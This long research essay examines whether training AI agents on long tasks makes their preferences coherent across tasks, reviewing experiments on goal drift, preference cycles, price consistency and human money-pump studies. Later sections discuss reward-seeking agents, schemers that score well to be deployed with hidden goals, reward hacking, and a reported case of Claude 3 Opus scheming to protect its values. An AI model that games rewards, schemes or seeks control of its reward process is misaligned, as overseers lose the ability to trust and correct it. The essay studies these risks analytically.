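Fewer errors are the easiest improvement to credit to reward, because frequent mistakes do so much damage in long tasks. Better recovery from mistakes is also easy to credit to reward, as long as the agent recovers in some training attempts and not in others.

Better memory is harder to attribute to training. An agent that keeps a list of what it has done will score higher on many long jobs, so reward should encourage the habit. In PushBench, however, the researchers supplied the list, and the gain came without any training. When a commercial agent gets better at keeping track of its work, the model may have learned to take better notes, or the company may have improved the software around it.

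An agent that drifts from its instructions during a training episode will usually score badly, so reward should discourage drift. This may be part of why newer models resist emails that argue against their goal. But an episode normally contains only the agent's own actions. Unless developers include half-finished work by an agent that went astray, reward never penalizes an agent for continuing another agent's drift. That would explain why resistance to pressure didn't carry over to inherited histories, although nobody has tested this explanation. Some of the steadiness also comes from reasoning during the task, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the change-of-goal test with reasoning than without it, and its training was the same in both cases.

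A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model, one on short episodes and the other on long ones, using the same kinds of work and the same amount of compute. Developers could then give both copies the history of a predecessor that drifted from its goal, a count of 100 with and without an external list, and a job that can't be done. If long episodes mainly reduce errors and improve note-taking, the second copy should do better at the count, especially without the list, but inherit drift as readily as the first. If they make the agent hold to its goal more steadily, the second copy should also correct the portfolio it inherits from the predecessor. The impossible job would show whether the second copy had learned when to stop.

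## Whether AI models' preferences agree across tasks

Even an agent that works steadily within each task may have preferences that conflict between tasks, like the coding assistant that valued a minute differently in two tasks. To find such conflicts, researchers collect many of a model's choices and check whether a single ranking fits them all. More capable models tend to look coherent on the simplest tests of this kind, but much less coherent when researchers ask about the same thing in more than one way.

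### How researchers measure a model's preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurements in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. The answers give a probability that the model picks one outcome over the other. For example, a model might pick the parrot over some other outcome 80% of the time.

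The next step is to fit a utility model to these probabilities. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², which allows for some noise in the answers. The predicted chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should pick the first about 80% of the time.

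A utility model with hundreds of adjustable numbers can fit a lot of data by accident, so researchers leave some choices out of the fitting and check how many of them the utility model predicts. Guessing would get half of them right. Researchers also draw three outcomes at random and check whether the AI model's choices among them form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so an AI model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

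### Coherence in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models. Preference cycles became much rarer as models became more capable, and the largest models produced them less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

The researchers also tested whether models' preferences have expected-utility structure. If they do, a lottery with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. The gap between a lottery's utility and the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes shrank as models became more capable. This was also true when the model had to estimate the probabilities, such as the chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election.

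A small average gap doesn't rule out violations of independence, though. In Allais's example, if the utility of nothing is 0, of $2,500 is 1 and of $2,400 is 0.965, an expected-utility maximizer would take the gamble in both choices. But a model that undervalued the first gamble by just 0.002 would take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the gamble in the second, as many people do. To find out whether models do this, researchers would have to ask them such pairs of questions.

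One result counts against full coherence, which also covers choices over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts after delays of up to five years. A hyperbolic curve, in which the discount for each extra month shrinks as the delay grows, fitted larger models' answers better than a constant monthly discount did. Suppose a model divides any sum by 1 plus 0.1 for each month of delay. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, which it values at $958. But if both payments are a year further off, it values them at $455 and $479, so it prefers the $1,150. Once that year has passed, it will prefer the $1,000 again. People often discount this way too. The experiment didn't test for such reversals, because one option was always immediate. The main analysis also left out models with inconsistent answers.

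All these choices come from one kind of task, answering a questionnaire. The coding assistant might rank Express, Budget and Secure consistently on a questionnaire but choose in a circle when each choice comes up in a different job. The same study has a hint of this. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, but Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

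### Choices between real tasks

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choices more realistic by requiring models to do the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models, the most capable of which were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 based mostly on real Quora questions. In another, it chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. The researchers cut off work on the professional tasks after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this in advance.

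On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). Part of this correlation could arise because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. If each pair appears once in random order, a model that always does this produces as many cycles as one that answers at random. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with strong position habits, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions but only −0.25 on the professional tasks. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 could easily be due to chance.

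They regard the unfiltered results as more representative because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is a fair description of the choices, but if the trend on the professional tasks comes mainly from stronger models no longer favouring one position, it is weak evidence about whether those models have settled values.

The models liked explaining concepts, disliked recommending products or making ethical judgements, and preferred scientific and technical tasks to real estate tasks. They were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and more capable models showed this tendency more strongly. Rewarding tasks separately does not determine preferences like these, just as it does not determine preferences about the demonstration and accounting jobs.

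Models from ten developers had similar preferences. The rank correlation between two models was typically about 0.79 for question types and around 0.5 to 0.6 for the professional tasks. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, which they suspect comes from training on much of the same text. If so, models get many of their preferences about tasks from pretraining, before any task reward, though developers also use similar methods in later training.

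### Improving one of the options

If an agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should still prefer A after A improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 "ladders", each containing seven versions of one outcome ordered from worst to best. A ladder might run from slight to complete protection for an endangered species. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed the comparison between a ladder and another outcome if its chance of picking the ladder's outcome never fell as that outcome improved.

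The average pass rate across 16 model set-ups was 59.5%, and the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed 80.1% of the time. The failures don't seem to come from confusion about which version was better, because models picked the better version in 97.3% of direct comparisons. A model can therefore prefer version 5 to version 4, but pick version 4 over a third outcome more often than it picks version 5 over that outcome.

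This test is strict because a single dip anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of going the wrong way, the pass rate would be about 60%. Most of the curves rose overall, so these results don't necessarily contradict the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Three outcomes drawn at random are usually easy to rank, but mistakes are most likely between neighbouring versions on a ladder because they are close together.

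These results cast doubt on the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, so the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5, an open model, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Scores also varied widely by subject. Models with reasoning passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom.

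### One ranking or several

A model might also give inconsistent answers because it switches between several rankings, each of which is consistent. Suppose the coding assistant answers a third of the time from the ranking Express, Budget, Secure, a third from Budget, Secure, Express, and a third from Secure, Express, Budget. Two times out of three, it then picks Express over Budget, Budget over Secure, and Secure over Express. Committee votes can produce the same kind of cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century.

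Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. Each type had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

In one case, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But when the choice was between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman. For nearly every model and task, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the choices came from one ranking plus random noise. Changes in wording and order didn't explain the result.

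But their test assumes the noise is the same for every item. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate the condition without any cycle. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. A model would pick the first over the second almost every time, but the first over the third only about 75% of the time. The condition requires the second figure to be at least as high as the first, so these choices violate it even though the ranking never changes. The choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman are stronger evidence because they form a cycle.

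Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. The mixture predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking mainly on the accident and half-life questions, and made little or no difference on jokes and cities. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the accidents, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five, and a sample of human answers needed between two and three.

The researchers call such a model a "parliament of thoughts", but the factual questions suggest that confusion may explain some of the results. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to have one ranking in which Denver was the third-largest of the 50 cities and another in which it was the 41st. This reflects confusion about Denver rather than two sets of values, and a model could similarly appear to have different values when it doesn't quite understand a moral dilemma.

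### Prices that don't add up

The coding assistant's two prices for a minute conflict in amount, and a model can rank everything consistently but still get amounts wrong. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They either asked for the most the person would pay for one item, or gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

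The answers should be consistent. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If both cost $250, the second would have to become $100 cheaper to be as attractive as the first. If the model's estimate of that discount is $60, no single set of values fits all three answers.

The researchers asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, to separate lasting conflicts from random variation. Every model failed the test of whether its answers fit a single set of values. Direct comparisons between the two kinds of question showed a reliable conflict in 41.7% to 87.5% of cases, depending on the model. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, the conflict was large enough to change which item came out ahead. Even the best-fitting set of values differed from the answers by 19% to 45% of the typical price for hotels, but by only 2% to 6% for flights and apartments.

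These are judgements about someone else's preferences, so a model could make them inconsistently even if its own preferences were coherent. But an agent that buys things for a user needs to make these judgements. If it prices items one at a time in some jobs and compares them in pairs in others, it may apply different values for the same user. People's preference reversals are a similar inconsistency.

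Models are more consistent within one well-defined kind of choice. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, but the strength of a preference between two investments could change when the researchers moved one of them to another position on the list or added a third that was plainly worse. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices then matched the target closely. Developers can therefore make a model consistent about something by deciding what it should prefer and training it on those preferences directly.

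### Outcomes that affect the model itself

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models would give up points to avoid something bad. Eight models were told to maximize their points in a game where they could choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 would also bring a consequence such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. A sixth version instead offered free time for choosing 2.

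Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, only five met the researchers' standard for coherent preferences, and 26 showed no trade-off. The lack of trade-offs is poor evidence of incoherence. A model that always picks 3 because the instructions call for points counts as making no trade-off, but it is behaving consistently. In nearly half the combinations, behaviour changed irregularly as the consequence became more severe, which is stronger evidence of incoherence. It is hard to attribute any stable preference to a model that accepts severe restrictions but refuses milder ones.

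### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

A model might rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring about the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven models. They first measured each model's preferences among outcomes of four types. Three types involved saving some number of people from a given country, people of a given religion, or animals of a given species. The fourth was government policies. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Some of this accuracy may come from a simple preference for saving more lives, but accuracy was still 92.1% for the policies.

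The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked near the top and once for an outcome it had ranked near the bottom. Three other models judged which piece was better without being told which outcome went with each.

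Across 8,400 pairs, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with a small effect or none. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A bigger difference in utility between the two outcomes didn't lead to better work for the preferred one. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

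The same set-up did detect other influences on quality:

| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The direct request for effort reliably improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations. Models also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. So they didn't ignore what the prompt said about consequences.

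The models in this experiment gave consistent answers about which outcomes they would prefer, but the answers didn't predict how well they worked. The word "preference" usually covers both, so we expect a person who says they would much rather save 1,000 lives than one to try harder when 1,000 lives depend on their work. The models' rankings are not evidence that they want the top-ranked outcomes in Soares's behaviorist sense of "want".

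Models' preferences may affect what they choose even when they don't affect how well they do tasks. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. An agent could therefore steer a project towards outcomes it ranks highly whenever the instructions leave it a choice, without working any harder.

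### Whether there was any effort to withhold

One objection is that developers train models to do their best whatever is at stake, so a model may be unable to try harder for an outcome it prefers. Similarly, a conscientious translator may care about charities but still not translate better for a client who supports one.

Zhou and Ackerman reply that the models could have done better. Directly asking for effort produced clearly better work than the ordinary prompt, but offering a highly preferred outcome did not, with a win rate of 48.6% against the ordinary prompt.

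This answers the simplest form of the objection, but the model may also infer from a request for effort what kind of work the user wants. When the prompt stressed the competition's importance, the reports on technical failures became about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer reports. A model that always tries to give users what they ask for would react to such a request, but not to which cause a sponsor will fund. Translations also became more fluent, which is harder to explain as a change in what the model thought the user wanted.

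If models do work this way, their effort depends on the instructions and not on how they rank the outcomes. That fits the view that training teaches models to pursue assigned goals. But these were short pieces of writing, and the models had no evidence that the sponsor existed. A stronger test would use a long task that takes sustained effort, such as finding 100 files. Researchers could check whether an agent persists longer, or uses more of a limited budget, when success leads to an outcome it prefers.

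### What these studies can say about training

As with the experiments on goal drift, none of these studies compares one model before and after training on long tasks. When more capable models are more coherent, long-task reward could be the cause, but so could training on more text, better reasoning or a better understanding of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues found the trend in models of GPT-4o's generation, which developers had probably trained very little on tasks lasting hours, so at least some of the trend must have another cause.

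The ladder experiment comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text passed the strict test 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. The two versions differ by everything developers did after that first stage, including teaching the model to answer questions at all. The researchers also scored them differently, using the probabilities the text-only version gave to each answer but counting the finished model's choices. A probability can fail the test by dipping a fraction of a percentage point, while a model that gives the same answer 20 times in a row passes. Both versions' scores followed a rising curve about equally closely, so much of the gap in pass rates may come from very small dips.

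In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. They trained these models on survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They varied the training method and the share of examples that matched each group, from 0% to 100%. All the models first learned to copy example answers. Some were then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers), GRPO, or both in either order.

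With every method, the models were more one-sided than the examples when they answered directly. If 70% of the examples matched one group, more than 70% of the model's answers did. This effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO, but GRPO was also worse at removing a model's existing one-sided preference. For some starting points, no mixture of examples could bring the model back to an even balance. This may be because the model gives nearly the same answer on every attempt, which leaves GRPO little to compare.

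The same might happen with long tasks. If a model has a strong preference and acts on it in every attempt, GRPO has no other behaviour to reinforce, even when a different choice would score better. Preferences that models pick up early could then survive much later training, whether or not they are consistent with each other.

Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because their training involved no long tasks. They also measured which group a model agreed with, not whether its answers were coherent. A model that agrees with Democrats on every question might still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or assign conflicting values to the same thing. The experiment shows that researchers can isolate the effects of individual training stages, at least in small models.

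### The missing experiment

Researchers could extend the previous section's comparison of short and long episodes by measuring both copies' preferences before, during and after training. They should include some factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger. If cycles become equally rare for factual questions and moral dilemmas, the model has probably just become more reliable at answering questions. If cycles become rarer only for questions of value, its preferences may have changed. Several training runs of each kind would show how much the results vary by chance.

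The researchers could place the same offer inside many jobs and find the most the agent will pay to save a minute in each one. Questionnaires wouldn't be enough, because the conflicts that matter most may appear only during work. The instructions would have to make clear that minutes and dollars are worth the same in every job. For the coding assistant, the highest of these prices ($5) is 50 times the lowest (10 cents). The ratio would be 1 for an agent that would pay the same amount per minute in every job.

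It would help to train a third copy on episodes that contain several jobs, with one budget and one final score. If success at long tasks brings general coherence, the ratio should fall in both copies trained on long episodes, even the one with a single job per episode. If training removes only the conflicts that lower a score, the ratio should fall mainly in the third copy. If agents become less coherent as they become more capable, the prices might vary more between attempts, even within the same job.

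The measurements would be fairly cheap, since Wang and colleagues spent about $800 running their 20 models. Training the copies would cost far more, but developers already train models on long tasks and could run the same tests on the versions they save during training. Without matched copies, they couldn't tell whether task length caused any change, but they could see whether preferences become more coherent as training proceeds.

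## Whether coherence learned in one setting carries over to others

When developers score each task separately, the reward doesn't determine how an agent's preferences in one task relate to its preferences in another. But a trained model still makes choices in every task, so something determines those preferences, and it might do so coherently. There are three main ways this could happen:

- The agent learns a general skill of avoiding waste and applies it to conflicts that no reward ever penalized.
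- The agent acquires one goal that works in every task, such as getting a high score.
- The agent reflects on its own choices, notices that some of them conflict, and repairs them.

### A general skill of avoiding waste

The best evidence about this skill comes from experiments in which people were penalized for inconsistencies in one setting and then made choices in another. Most of these experiments use preference reversals like those mentioned earlier. Typically, people choose a safer bet, such as 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, but put a higher price on a riskier one, such as a much smaller chance of winning $16.

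Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes how Joyce Berg and colleagues turned preference reversals into a money pump in 1985. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells them the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $3. The person has lost $2 and owns neither bet. After people went through this, their average number of reversals on six pairs of bets fell from 2.42 to 1.60. In a group that faced no money pump, it fell only from 1.89 to 1.68.

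Chu and Chu (1990) tested whether the lesson carries over to new bets. They repeated the money pump with one pair of bets until the person's prices and choice agreed, and then moved on to another pair. The 29 people who reversed on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. From the numbers that Braga gives, we can compare people who had already lost money this way with people who hadn't:

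| Pair of bets | Reversals among people already money-pumped | Reversals among people never money-pumped |
|---|---|---|
| First | – | 29 of 83 |
| Second | 5 of 29 | 11 of 54 |
| Third | 1 of 40 | 6 of 43 |

By the third pair, the people in the middle column reversed less often, even though all of them had reversed at least once and so might be expected to reverse more often than the others. This suggests that they had learned something that applied to new bets. But only seven people reversed on that pair, so the difference could be due to chance.

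It is also unclear what they learned. Nobody in this experiment played a bet, so people only had to make their answers agree and had no reason to report what they really thought the bets were worth.

*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) tested whether market-like discipline affects choices outside the market. After experiencing this discipline, people also became more consistent in hypothetical choices, where no one could exploit them. Some of these choices involved environmental experiences, such as a chance of seeing a grizzly bear. This is the clearest evidence that consistency can spread to settings where nothing enforces it.

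However, people mostly became consistent by lowering their prices for long shots. A 2007 follow-up by Cherry and Shogren found that money-pumping also tended to lower people's prices for unlikely prizes even when they weren't comparing pairs of bets. So at least part of what carried over was a habit of pricing long shots lower. This removes the usual kind of reversal, but someone who lowers their prices too far will start making the opposite kind, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safer bet.

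Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Cox and Grether (1996), where people sold bets in repeated auctions. Braga's percentages imply that out of 60 choices, the usual reversals fell from 27 to 10 between the first and fifth auctions, while the opposite kind rose from 2 to 8. Total reversals therefore fell from 29 to 18, but nearly half of those that remained were of the opposite kind.

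### What traders learn

Experience in ordinary markets takes longer to have an effect. In a typical exchange experiment, people receive one of two items at random and can swap it for the other. About half should want to swap, but far fewer usually do. This reluctance, called the endowment effect, is a kind of context-dependence, because people favour whichever item they happen to own.

List (2003) studied traders of sports memorabilia and found no significant endowment effect among the most experienced, who made at least six trades a month and had typically done so for years. This may partly be because people without the effect are more likely to become traders. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because the effect weakened when researchers later induced some people at a sportscard show near Chicago to gain trading experience.

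List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, used a similar approach to study consistency more directly. They gave market experience to some of their more than 380 participants, aged 6 to 18, and tested whether participants' choices conflicted, much as Echenique and colleagues did with grocery purchases. A related paper studied more than 800 people and concluded that the market is a "catalyst" for consistent preferences, according to its abstract as quoted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2009).

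Traders may be learning about trading rather than about what they want. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about which item to choose from uncertainty about the trade itself, and conjecture that the second matters more. If so, someone who has traded many baseball cards may be willing to swap a mug for a pen even if their preferences between mugs and pens have become no more coherent.

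Markets don't remove every inconsistency. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports on repeated markets without a money pump. The gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decline.

Only some mistakes in a market lose you money. Suppose you value a mug at $3 but bid $5, and other people's bids set the price. If the price is $6, you don't buy the mug. If it is $2, you buy the mug for less than you value it. You lose money only if the price falls between $3 and $5, so you could keep overbidding for a long time without any reason to stop. People in repeated markets also tend to move their bids towards earlier prices, even when those prices carry no information about what the item is worth to them. Their bids can then become more alike without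 reflecting their preferences any better.

### Whether an agent could learn the skill

An AI agent might learn a broader lesson than people in these experiments did, because it practises on thousands of jobs that share many kinds of waste, such as repeated searches, needless purchases, and work it later has to undo. As Yudkowsky argued, reward should favour general ways of making plans fit together, and an agent with that skill will probably waste less in new kinds of job too.

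But waste across jobs is harder to spot than waste within one job. When the coding assistant refuses to pay 50 cents to save a minute in the accounting job, nothing in that job shows that it paid $4 to save a minute in the demonstration job. To notice the waste, it would need to know about both decisions and that the company values both minutes equally.

An assistant that gets good at working out what its employer values could still put the same price on a minute in both jobs without ever comparing them. Its consistency would come from an accurate belief about the company, and long tasks select for accurate beliefs. But the price would change when the assistant started working for someone else, so this would not be a stable preference of its own.

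The human experiments therefore make it plausible that training against waste reduces some waste that was never penalized, but they don't suggest that it produces preferences that are consistent across all settings. Transfer worked best between tasks with the same structure, and people who shop consistently don't necessarily handle risk consistently.

### One goal for every task

Reward-seeking means pursuing a high score as a goal in itself, whatever the task. The *AI Goals Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario about the development of advanced AI, lists it among several goals that training could produce. Another is to pursue things that were only correlated with reward during training.

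A reward-seeking assistant would have the same goal in every job, but it would still value a minute at two different rates and have circular preferences among hosts wherever doing so raised its scores. These inconsistencies would not conflict with its goal of getting reward.

Whether a reward-seeking assistant counts as coherent depends on how we describe outcomes. It ranks them consistently if we describe them by their scores, and that ranking could even have expected-utility structure, but it has no stable ranking if we describe them in minutes, dollars and hosts. Reward-seeking would thus unify the assistant's behaviour, but its preferences about the world would vary as much as the scoring rules do.

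Even an agent's preferences among scores could be incomplete. An agent that cares only about its score in the current episode has no preference about which of two other episodes should go well. An agent that cares about its total score over many episodes does have such a preference, but it has to compare points from different tasks, and training doesn't set their relative value.

It is also hard to predict what a reward-seeker would do when no one is scoring it. It might act as if it were in training, just in case, and its behaviour would then depend on its guess about how it would be scored.

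Longer episodes would give a reward-seeker more room to plan. If an episode lasts a month, Carlsmith says, a reward-seeker has an incentive to support attempts to seize control of the reward process that would bring it reward within that month. But he points out that training still puts no direct pressure on it to care about anything after the episode, and penalizes it if it sacrifices reward for something later. Still, he thinks long episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the agent gets used to thinking about long-term consequences. An agent with such a goal would have a reason to pursue it across many separate jobs, which is much closer to what Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind.

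### Why reward doesn't settle which motives an agent has

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains why several very different motives fit the same reward. It treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence the AI's actions, often only in certain contexts. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high reward. To predict which patterns will survive, we can ask what actions each one would cause and how much those actions would help it keep its influence.

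In their main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. At least three kinds of agent could earn the highest possible reward:

- A reward-seeker tries to get a high score because that is what it wants.
- A schemer has some long-term goal, and it earns a high score so that developers will deploy it in a form that still has that goal.
- A "kludge" has a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, which add up to the best behaviour.

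All three behave the same way in training. A reward-seeker has one goal in every task, while a kludge may have a different motive for each kind of task, so models with very different degrees of coherence across tasks can earn the highest reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris think people are too quick to conclude that a schemer, at least, must have consistent preferences about the world. They note that Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes, but has done so to protect animal-welfare values in some contexts and harmlessness in others. They acknowledge that the model may care about both in both contexts, but an AI could equally have long-term goals that depend on the context.

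Mallen and Shlegeris offer a reason to expect kludges of specialized motives to give way to a more general one. Suppose the coding assistant starts practising a kind of job for which it has no specialized motive, but it can tell what would score well. A general desire to score well would lead to high-scoring actions immediately, so training would strengthen that desire. Each new kind of job would strengthen it again. They compare this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing every text.

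This seems like the best argument for expecting varied training to unify an agent's motives. But it depends on how varied the scoring rules are, not just the jobs. If developers train an agent on 10,000 jobs but use only three kinds of score, three motives could be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this highly plausible. They add that narrow habits may be faster, since the agent doesn't have to work out how each action affects its score, while general motives may be simpler to represent.

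The motive that strengthens could also be a desire to follow the instructions rather than to seek reward, as in the view that task reward teaches only pursuit of the assigned goal. An agent with this motive would handle new tasks as well as a reward-seeking agent wherever the score matched the instructions. The two motives would lead to different behavior when the score rewards something the instructions forbid, such as tampering with a test.

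Developers could try to tell an AI's possible motives apart with what Mallen and Shlegeris call "honest tests", in which they credibly offer the AI high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker should accept. An AI that mainly wants to be deployed should refuse, because accepting would make developers try to remove the tendency. An AI that follows its usual instructions should presumably refuse too, so a refusal would not show which of these last two motives the AI had. According to *From personas to intentions*, most existing methods for studying AI personas don't collect evidence that can distinguish competing explanations of a model's motives.

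### How far trained traits travel

The selection model assumes that training finds whatever scores best, but real training often doesn't. Mallen and Shlegeris say that many current models probably never try some high-scoring ways of cheating during training, and so stay closer to their behaviour after pretraining. Finding out how far a trained trait spreads therefore requires experiments.

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the job. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, examined its connection with broader misbehaviour. Such traits can also be limited to one setting. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a real model, studied by Anthropic researchers, whose motives differed between settings. It aimed to reward hack when coding but behaved well in chat.

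Good behaviour can also carry over from one setting to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from deciding what to do yourself. Training models instead on cases that resembled the test improved their test scores but not their results on separate audits.

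How far a trait spreads seems to depend on how developers teach it. Kutasov and colleagues also got improvements from stories about AIs that behave well and from documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. These methods may give a model a general idea of how to act, while practice on one kind of case may teach it to handle only that kind. Task reward looks more like such practice, although long tasks are much more varied than a single test.

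Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers design character training to give a model the same values everywhere. If even this often fails, we shouldn't expect task reward, which has no such aim, to do it reliably.

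A habit can also spread to new settings without making the assistant's preferences coherent. Suppose training teaches the coding assistant to choose whichever host is best on the feature a job emphasizes. If it applies this habit to every job, it will make the familiar circular choices among Express, Budget and Secure.

In other cases, a habit that spreads will make choices agree. If the assistant's willingness to pay $5 to save a minute spread to the accounting job, it would use the same price in both settings. Its choices would then be coherent, even though the company might want a different price. To find out whether coherence carries over, researchers therefore have to check whether choices in different settings fit together, as well as whether they resemble what the model learned in training. The studies of reward hacking and character training measured good and bad behaviour, not whether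 a single ranking fits all of a model's choices.

### Reflection

An agent could also make its preferences coherent by thinking about them. It might notice that it paid $4 for one minute and refused to pay 50 cents for another, and decide on a single price. Grace meant this kind of self-reform when she described a force towards coherence.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original post, says that reflection "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations" and that the model leaves it out. The follow-up compares reflection to human culture, which explains many human desires that natural selection doesn't. If AIs develop something similar, what task reward selects for may matter less than what agents decide after training.

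A little evidence suggests that people can repair inconsistencies through understanding alone. In the 2007 experiments by Cherry and Shogren, some people who only heard hypothetical examples of money pumps and lost no money also became more consistent. In a study by Peter Bohm, 26 students had five days to say which of two used cars they preferred and to bid on both. None bid more for the car they liked less. Braga doubts that the cars would have produced reversals anyway, but suggests that people with one pair to consider and plenty of time may see the connection between their answers.

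There is much less evidence about AI models. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning before answering made most of the models they tested more consistent about improved outcomes, though it made one less consistent. But each model reasoned about only one question at a time. None of the studies described here shows an agent finding a conflict between its choices in separate jobs, resolving it, and keeping to that resolution in later jobs.

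Current agents may not be steady enough to do this over long periods. The follow-up post says that they "kind of fall apart in very long contexts" and that their errors often build up instead of correcting themselves. An agent that can't keep track of which files it has submitted would struggle to audit its own preferences.

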